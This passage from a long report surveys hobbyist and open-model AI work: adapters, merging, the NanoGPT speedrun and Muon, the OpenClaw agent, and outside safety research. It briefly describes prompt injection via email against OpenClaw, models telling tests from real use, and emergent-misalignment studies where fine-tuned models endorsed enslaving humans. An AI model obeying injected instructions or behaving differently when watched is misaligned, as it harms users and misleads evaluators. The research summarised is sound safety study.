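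B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently or share the adapter as a separate file. The first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 128 attention matrices of this size, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. A set of adapters for all of them would take 34 megabytes at 16 bits, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, so a hobbyist can keep dozens of sets and switch between them.

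QLoRA combined the two techniques by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits while training the adapter at higher precision. Dettmers and colleagues used it to turn a 65-billion-parameter model into a competent assistant with a day's training on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, and smaller models fit on gaming cards.

Adapters such as LoRA work less well when a model has a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA at typical ranks fell well short of full fine-tuning on large collections of code and mathematics, though it preserved more of the model's other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on smaller datasets and in reinforcement learning. Hobbyists mostly want a particular tone, format or narrow skill, for which LoRA is well suited. Fine-tuning of any kind can also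 weaken a model's safeguards.

Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and says Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. These derivatives include full fine-tunes and merges as well as adapters, and many have probably had few users.

### Merging models and extending their memory

Merging produces a new model without further training. If two people fine-tune the same base model, one for fiction and the other for code, a third can subtract the base weights from each version and add both differences back to the base, in whatever proportions work best. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) described this method, and hobbyists were already blending image generators in a similar way. Merging language models became popular after Charles Goddard published mergekit, a free tool that can do it without a graphics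 card. Some hobbyists also stacked layers from different models, as in Goliath, a 120-billion-parameter model made from two versions of Llama 2 70B. There is little theory for predicting which merges will work, so people try many and keep the best, which makes it easy to select for lucky benchmark scores. Companies also use merging, as Meta did when it averaged models from different training runs to make Llama 3.

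In June 2023, hobbyists and Meta's researchers independently found nearly the same way to make LLaMA read longer texts. LLaMA represents each token's position as a set of rotations, and it had only seen positions up to 2,048 in training. Its output degraded sharply beyond that point. A hobbyist with the username kaiokendev compressed the positions so that token 8,192 got the rotation that token 2,048 used to have, then trained a LoRA adapter to get the model used to the tighter spacing. Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta published the same idea that month in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*. They credited kaiokendev's blog post as concurrent work that they had learned of just before release, and mentioned the discussion on Reddit and GitHub. Their paper went further, testing models of up to 65 billion parameters on texts of up to 32,768 tokens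 and giving a mathematical argument for why the method is stable. Within days, Bowen Peng, posting on Reddit as bloc97, shared a variant that needed no fine-tuning. Peng later developed the idea with Quesnelle and colleagues in *YaRN* (2023), which credits both Meta and kaiokendev. DeepSeek later used YaRN in its V3 model.

The context-length episode is good evidence that hobbyists can contribute to research when an idea takes little computing power to test. But the work depended on Meta's weights having leaked, and kaiokendev could not have run Meta's larger experiments at home.

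### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best model a single high-end gaming card could run was 6 to 12 months behind the best model in the world. The card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Epoch fitted one trend line to the leading models and another to the best models small enough for such a card, then measured the average gap between the two. The gap was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

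LG's EXAONE 4.0 has 32 billion parameters and came out in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

Epoch's limit on model size leaves room in memory for more than the weights. The card has about 29.8 gibibytes of usable memory. Epoch set aside 6.6 for the model's record of the conversation so far, assuming a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 for other overheads. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit models, the remaining memory holds about 40 billion parameters. But reasoning models can generate 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would increase the record to about 15 gibibytes and reduce the limit to about 25 billion parameters. The lag for demanding work is therefore probably longer than the headline figure. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular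 benchmarks, and the longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that.

The estimate is now old. Epoch AI had not published a newer one for consumer hardware by late October 2026, and its four-month figure from May covers open-weight models of any size, including those that need a data-centre server. In a 2026 talk written up by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 was a few months behind closed models, the models a gaming card could run would then be nearly two years behind. This is one practitioner's forecast, and Osman calls it conservative, but I'd guess the lag for home users has grown as the strongest open models have become too large for their computers.

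### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is harder to classify because its author, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, didn't alter a model. He built a program that turns a language model into a personal agent. The agent runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, change files and run commands. *Agents Unleashed* describes how the agent keeps its memory in plain text files, including one about the user and another, SOUL.md, with rules for the agent's behaviour. Both the user and the agent can edit these files.

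The first version of OpenClaw took about an hour to build, according to the blogger xergioalex, and only passed messages between WhatsApp and Anthropic's Claude. Steinberger then wrote most of the program with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running five to ten copies at once. The project, earlier named Clawdbot and then Moltbot, spread quickly in early 2026. The security company AISLE reported that by February it had 200,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and a backlog of 3,400 proposed code changes. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, according to IBM. By mid-2026, OpenClaw was claiming 4.5 million new agents a week, which is not a count of users.

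Security did not keep pace. An agent like this holds passwords and can run commands, so an attacker who gains control of it may gain control of everything it can reach. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that the agent may obey, which is called prompt injection. One early flaw, described in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), made the program connect to an address in a web link without asking. *ASTELD* (2026) compiled outside reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000 had known flaws that let an attacker run code on them. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about security and identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types. Those numbers show how varied the problems were, but not how often anyone exploited them.

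OpenClaw argues on its blog that being open helped it become safer quickly, and some evidence supports this. AISLE ran its own AI system on the public code and found 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by February. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that by September the security firm Trail of Bits had completed an audit confirming 24 flaws, none critical, and the developers had repaired all that needed action. But the audit was part of an OpenAI programme, so openness wasn't the only thing that helped. Repairing flaws also doesn't fix risky defaults. According to ClawBeat's summary, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), version 2.0, released in August, introduced a sandbox to contain untrusted code but left it off by default, and stored passwords unencrypted.

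On 15 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also approached him, and that he wanted access to OpenAI's newest technology. According to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source.

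The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. The foundation says Steinberger "keeps making the calls". He also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on shared improvements. OpenAI has promised to keep the project independent, but an OpenAI employee has the final say on it, and I don't think the promise fully resolves that conflict of interest.

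OpenClaw shows that one person can build an important AI product without training a model or asking a large company's permission. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher at IBM, said it challenges the idea that a single provider must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. Microsoft and NVIDIA built products on it within months. Users can also switch the underlying model, which makes it easier to leave a provider.

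The agent still needs a model, and the two defaults were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude, the user's files stay on their own hardware, but whatever the agent sends to the model goes to Anthropic, which can raise the price or refuse service. Users who run Llama or NVIDIA's Nemotron on their own hardware avoid this, but they usually get a weaker agent. Steinberger was therefore independent of the large companies in deciding what to build, but much less so in how he built and ran it.

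OpenClaw's permissive MIT licence protects its users more than its governance does. Anyone can copy the code and continue developing it without Steinberger, the foundation or OpenAI. Developers can also start again, as Gavriel Cohen did with NanoClaw, a smaller agent designed to be safer. Koetsier reports in *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer* that it attracted thousands of GitHub stars within a few weeks.

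## Small-scale training experiments and what carries over to large models

Hobbyists who compress, fine-tune or merge a published model don't change how it was originally trained. A smaller group of outsiders studies the training process itself, using models small enough to train from scratch in minutes or hours on rented chips. The finished models are about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, so almost nobody wants them, but the methods are valuable because a trick that makes a small model cheaper to train might do the same for a model that costs millions.

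### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known of these projects is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest grew out of work by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, who reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in May 2024. Karpathy's run took 45 minutes, and its result became the standard for the contest.

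Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an early 2025 copy of the project's front page, gives the rules. A model must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on about 10.5 million tokens of web text that it didn't see in training. Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%.

Contestants can change nearly anything about the network and how it learns, but they can't alter the training or test text. Because results vary from run to run, contestants have to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average meets the target. Eight H100s rent for about $24 an hour. At that price, Karpathy's run would cost $18 and a three-minute run $1.20, plus the rental for several minutes of preparation.

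| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and a newer way of representing word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimiser |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster processing of long stretches of text |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller training batches |
| October 2025 | About 2.3 minutes | Some 20 small changes |
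| June 2026 | 79.7 seconds | Many more small changes |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | A lookup table of phrases |

By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records between them. Each record comes with its code, so the next contestant can start from the best version. One of the most productive early contributors, who worked on four of the first 21 records, goes by the username Grad62304977. A lot of the progress was ordinary engineering. Upgrading PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train neural networks, cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12. Other changes were new, and according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the 2025 improvements had not been published outside the project.

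The latest record, unlike the others, gives the model hints about which token comes next. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The hints are the most common continuations, and the model learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only a few times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4–4.6, while the record model's loss was 0.03–0.19. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

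Brunborg's table cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, making the total speed-up since May 2024 about 400-fold. But the model needs the table to reach the target, and nobody has trained a network to match GPT-2 in 6.7 seconds without such a table.

### How Muon works

The speedrun's most important product is Muon, which Jordan introduced in October 2024 with the researcher Jeremy Bernstein. Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that calculates how to change the weights after each batch of text. The usual choice, AdamW, calculates a separate step size for every weight. Chugh points out in *Muon* that this ignores how most weights belong to a matrix and act together. Muon updates each matrix as a whole, in three steps.

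1. **Momentum.** The training program calculates the gradient G, a matrix showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Muon adds G to a decaying total of earlier gradients, M ← μM + G, where μ is a number slightly below 1. This smooths out the noise from individual batches.
2. **Orthogonalisation.** Any matrix can be written as M = USVᵀ. U and V describe a set of independent directions, and S lists how strongly M acts in each one. Muon replaces M with approximately O = UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives them all nearly equal strength.
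3. **Update.** Muon changes the weights by W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose M acts in only two directions, with strengths of 10 and 0.5. Muon first divides M by its overall size, which reduces the strengths to 0.999 and 0.050. It then applies this formula to each strength s five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The results are 0.70 and 0.76, so a 20-to-1 difference has almost disappeared. This helps, plausibly because a few strong directions would otherwise dominate every update, and the model would be slow to learn anything that depends on the weak ones.

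Calculating the strengths directly would be too slow, so Muon gets the same effect by multiplying matrices, which AI chips do very quickly. Bernstein and a colleague, Laker Newhouse, had suggested this procedure, the Newton–Schulz iteration, in a 2024 paper. Jordan's group then adjusted its three coefficients by experiment, partly in an earlier speedrun for image recognition. They found that the strengths only needed to end up between about 0.7 and 1.1, rather than at exactly 1. In the language speedrun, the model learned about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and Muon added less than 2% to the running time.

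### What large models needed

Moonshot AI tested Muon at a much larger scale within months. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that Muon took about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. They used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, nearly 8,000 times as many as the three-minute speedrun used.

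The original Muon did not carry over to this scale unchanged, partly because its updates shrink as matrices grow. After orthogonalisation, the entries of a square matrix with n rows have a typical size of 1/√n. That is 0.036 in the speedrun's network, where n is 768, but 0.016 in a network with matrices of 4,096 rows. The same learning rate therefore moves each weight less than half as far in the larger network, and the model learns too slowly. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. This keeps the typical size of the entries at 0.2 for any matrix, close to what AdamW produces, so developers can reuse learning rates already tuned for AdamW.

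Over long runs, the weights also kept growing. *Scaling Is Not Plug-and-Play*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, compares this growth to a random walk, which drifts further from its starting point the longer it continues. A speedrun ends too soon for this to do much harm. Moonshot addressed the problem with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Another problem appeared when Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Some of the values that control attention could become so large that the loss suddenly jumped. Moonshot added a cap on them and named the result MuonClip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 as other large models pretrained with Muon.

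Estimates of how much Muon saves vary widely. *Muon* (2025), a separate set of experiments, found that the optimizer needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute, in line with Moonshot's result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that Muon saved only 10–15% of training tokens. Compute is proportional to tokens for a model of a given size, so these results conflict. Differences in how carefully each team tuned AdamW may explain part of the gap, since a poorly tuned baseline makes any new method look better. Three companies that spend millions on each run have adopted Muon, which is stronger evidence that it works than any one of these figures, though it doesn't show how much they save.

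All three companies publish their weights. The leading closed developers disclose much less about their training, so outsiders can't tell whether they use Muon too. They are free to use it, and a company with a larger training budget would save more money from the same percentage efficiency gain. Open discoveries like Muon can lower the cost of competing with the largest companies without necessarily narrowing their lead.

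Smaller projects have benefited as well. Muon is now part of PyTorch, which offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's scaling. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of open Portuguese language models, compared AdamW alone with AdamW combined with Muon on about 25 billion tokens. Training was much steadier with Muon, so the full run used it too.

Muon is less useful to the many hobbyists who only fine-tune other people's models. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that in Moonshot's tests, Muon did no better than AdamW at fine-tuning a public model. Part of the problem seems to be a mismatch between the optimisers used for pretraining and fine-tuning, and most older open models were pretrained with AdamW.

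### nanochat and the cost of GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, covers more of the process than the speedrun does. Its code pretrains a small model on raw text, fine-tunes it into a chatbot, and provides a chat window, all for about $100 in chip rental. The chatbot is far too weak to replace a commercial one, but a student can read and change every stage of the code that produced it.

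nanochat also has a leaderboard, which records how quickly contributors can match the largest version of GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters. It uses a score called CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a model can't qualify just by predicting one collection of web text well. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison from January 2026. OpenAI's original run in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. nanochat passed the same score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Karpathy credited many of the latest improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun.

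That is roughly a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, a good part of it due to cheaper computing. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the price of a given amount of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Better data, software and training methods would then account for the remaining factor of about 60. Gundlach puts the gain from better methods alone, with the data and model size held constant, at about 1.6 times a year.

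### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy published autoresearch, which hands the experiments to an AI coding agent. The system has three main files. One prepares the data and stays fixed. Another contains the model and the training program, about 630 lines of code that the agent can rewrite freely. The third holds the human's instructions about what to investigate. The agent edits the code, trains a small model for five minutes and checks the loss on unseen text. It keeps the change if the loss has improved and undoes it if not, then tries another.

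*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart that Karpathy published with the code. The chart covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Most of the successful changes adjusted settings, for example by halving the batch size or letting the learning rate fall over a longer part of the run. In a separate two-day trial on nanochat, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026).

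If an agent tries 700 changes and judges them all on the same test text, a few will look helpful by luck. Karpathy therefore applied the 20 changes together to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the gains added up and carried over to the larger model. Training took 11% less time. This is good evidence that the gains weren't just luck, but a 24-layer nanochat model is only about as capable as GPT-2.

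### Why small results can fail at scale

An improvement that works in a small model can be useless in a large one. Some problems appear only when a model is big or its training is long, as Moonshot discovered with Muon. Small-scale tests can also miss methods that do little for a small model but a lot for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found in earlier work that a few innovations save proportionally more compute at larger scales, and that these have had large effects on overall progress. Gundlach saw no clear example among the speedrun's records. Participants are unlikely to find such innovations in a contest that rewards only what immediately helps a tiny model.

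Another danger is that contestants tune their changes to the test. After nearly 100 records judged on the same text, some changes exploit details of that text or of the scoring. One contestant saved about half a second by matching a limit on the number of documents per batch to the contest's own dataset. Another saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible continuations during the final evaluation. These changes are fair in a race, but we can learn little from them about how to train a better model.

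Gains can also shrink when a method is combined with many others. *NorMuon*, which describes a refinement of Muon, reports 11% better training efficiency than Muon on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. When contestants added NorMuon to the speedrun, the record fell by 0.6%, from 141.5 to 140.7 seconds, though adjusting NorMuon's settings soon saved another 1.9 seconds.

Large runs have different bottlenecks too. In a race that lasts less than a minute, starting the software and loading the data can take a noticeable share of the time, but they hardly matter in a run lasting weeks. When a developer trains across thousands of chips, moving data between them can become a bottleneck. Muon adds to this problem because it works on a whole matrix at once, and large models often have their matrices split across several chips. NVIDIA measured the slowdown on 256 of its chips, using a model the size of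 Kimi K2. After specialised engineering, the model trained about 2% more slowly per chip with Muon than with AdamW, a small loss if Muon really halves the compute needed.

The best direct test of the speedrun as a whole comes from October 2024, when Jordan scaled up that month's code to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, which was 2.5 times cheaper than Karpathy's $576 version. At 124 million parameters, the same month's code was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. One comparison measures cost and the other speed, but they fit Gundlach's finding that the gains are somewhat larger in small models. Jordan agrees that some of the techniques probably won't scale, and gives the example of softcapping, which limits how confident a model's predictions can become. It's an odd example, because the contestants had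 borrowed softcapping from Google's Gemma 2, which was already much larger than GPT-2.

One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to hobbyists getting better at growing *E. coli*, and thought it unlikely to produce a substantial advance for large-scale training. That is probably true of most of the records, but Muon was such an advance, and one success that large may justify many one-second improvements. Moonshot, however, had to supply the chips to test Muon at large scale and the engineers to fix it. Volunteers can sometimes pool computers over the internet to train larger models, but nearly all of them still can't run a proper test at Moonshot's scale. It is also uncertain whether the results of safety experiments on small models carry over to large ones.

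### Whether AI agents favour people with more chips

Autoresearch seems at first to favour hobbyists because it runs on a single data-centre chip, works overnight and requires little knowledge of how to train a model. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* reports 22 experiments completed overnight and an improvement of 64%. An improvement that large mostly shows that the starting point was poor, but the blogger hadn't adjusted anything by hand.

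People with more chips can run the same loop many more times. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models and rents out computing power, describes giving two agents its idle chips for about two weeks. The agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, competed in a version of the speedrun where contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and aim to reach the target in the fewest training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours of chip time, which would cost around $42,000 at $3 an hour. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

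The agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas, none improved on the baseline. Claude's winning version relied on Contra-Muon, a variant that a human contestant had posted on GitHub, and Claude found it only because someone had restarted the program. The staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. If agents are much better at combining ideas than at inventing them, hobbyists who publish their work are supplying ideas to whoever can afford the largest search.

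Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips. Its scores imply that the human record had by then fallen to about 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came closest, with 2,726 steps after nearly nine days. It had closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and the human record after the first day, and 82% by the end.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Fable 5 got slightly further in its first day than Claude Opus 4.8 did in three. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, closed 52% of the gap and finished ahead of every OpenAI model tested. A hobbyist can therefore do this kind of research with an open-weight model, but would make much less progress than with the best closed models.

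Companies have begun to use the contest themselves. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that OpenAI used a version of the speedrun to test GPT-5.6 Sol's research ability. Prime Intellect also says it has no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale or be used to train a real model. Recursive, a company that builds AI systems to do AI research, has entered both Karpathy's and Jordan's contests. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports reaching the previous best loss on the autoresearch task 1.3 times as fast, and Wang (2026) describes how the company's system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Less than five months later, Brunborg announced the 6.7-second record on a personal website.

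## Outside scrutiny and safety research on open models

Outsiders also experiment on open models to learn how they work and how they go wrong. Having the weights helps researchers mainly by letting them run experiments that a closed service doesn't allow. Supporters of openness often compare this to open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a fault, but nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code.

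### What access to weights allows

With the weights, a researcher can record and alter a model's internal activity, meaning the output of each unit in the network while the model answers a question. If switching off a group of units stops a model from recalling a fact, that is much better evidence of what the units do than seeing them active during recall. *Neuron Persona Library*, a small online project, turned each of the 442,368 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B up once and down once, one neuron at a time, and asked the model who it was after each change. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as "a smallpox virus."

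Researchers can repeat each other's work on the same model because downloaded weights don't change, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, which about 100 research papers had relied on, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. OpenAI restored access for researchers after complaints. Even with the weights, researchers can't always reproduce results exactly. In *Neuron Persona Library*, about a third of the replies from strongly altered models changed just because the software processed the questions in different groups.

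Researchers who have a model's weights can also run controlled comparisons. They can fine-tune several copies of the model on datasets that differ in one respect, save each copy every few steps, and see when the copies' behaviour diverges. Companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models don't usually provide the intermediate copies.

Researchers can also run tests that the developer can't watch or influence. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good answers may be misleading even in private tests. Researchers with the weights can at least look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, and try suppressing those signs.

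### What weights alone still hide

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math shows why researchers may need a model's training data as well as its weights. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on MATH-500, a popular mathematics test, by 21 percentage points by rewarding its answers at random during reinforcement learning. Random rewards did little for Llama or OLMo. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues suggested that Qwen may have memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of questions, Qwen's rate fell to zero.

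Qwen's training data almost certainly included the test questions. Alibaba had published the model's weights but not its data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer this from the model's behaviour, and nobody outside the company could measure how much the questions had helped by retraining the model without them.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then unexpectedly misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. A copy trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did a copy trained on examples where the user asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The misbehavior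 therefore seemed to depend more on the harm to an unsuspecting user than on the code itself.

The 20% figure overstates how common the effect was. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose those eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in a closed model, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but most of the work to explain it has used open models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, more than with insecure code, and 99% made sense, compared with 67% in the earlier open model. The effect appeared even in a Qwen model with half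 a billion parameters, where about 8% of answers were misaligned. That model takes one gigabyte of memory at 16 bits, so a student can repeat the experiment on a laptop. In a larger model, training a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA, was enough to cause the effect.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, collecting more than a million answers. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Differences in training data probably explain much of the conflict with the small-model work. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the three bad-advice datasets and found misalignment in 26.8% to 34.5% of answers.

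In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the data matters by rewriting the same content as advice or as code. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also measured, in six open models before the harmful training, how similar the internal activity was for the training examples and for each test question. The models later tended to give worse answers to questions that were closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Li and colleagues therefore reject the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona, and argue instead that it applies what it learned to questions it already represents in a similar way to the training examples.

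Some follow-up work has weakened earlier claims. Researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a Qwen model recover after only 40 examples. They then noticed that the good answers in their dataset were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless but unpopular aesthetic tastes, after which 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) still counted as misaligned. Rates of a few per cent are therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment, and the 8% in the half-billion-parameter model isn't far above 5.9%.

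This is roughly how outside scrutiny should work. Teams with no access to OpenAI's weights repeated a surprising result, found conditions where it failed, caught a mistake in how people had measured recovery, and found a practical remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during fine-tuning and found that a model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually avoided it. OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they had to lower the learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

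### Tracing behaviour to the training data

Researchers need a fully open model to answer some questions. EleutherAI built Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for such research (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). It trained all of them on text in the same order and published 154 snapshots of each, so researchers can determine exactly what text a model had been trained on by any point in its training.

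The Pythia team used the published order of the training data to study memorisation, which matters when that data contains private or copyrighted text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then looked up where each memorised passage had appeared in training. Position made almost no difference to whether a passage was memorised, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by putting it early in the training run. Researchers with only the weights could have shown that Pythia memorises text, but not that the order has little effect.

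The researchers also retrained the models from a saved snapshot, repeating the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers on tests of gender bias, and the effect grew with model size. This is much stronger evidence about the cause of a bias than finding stereotypes in both the data and the answers.

OLMo allows similar work on newer and more capable models. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that match its training text word for word, searching trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that document.

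### Whether individual neurons make sense

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. For years, most of them thought individual neurons were poor units to study because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network's output.

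In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

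Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. An estimated 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The essay calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the model's selected expert blocks and switched off the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

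Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published a test of these results on 23 open models. Goodfire had left one block of neurons untouched because it is active for every token. That block has 512 neurons, so the true share kept was

(320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) = 18%

and not 7.8%. inneratom-ai found that a better choice of neurons could reduce this to 12%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an explanation that involves 286,000 of them is not easy to follow.

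Other research supports part of Cammarata's argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons were as good as sparse autoencoders for tracing a computation using few parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

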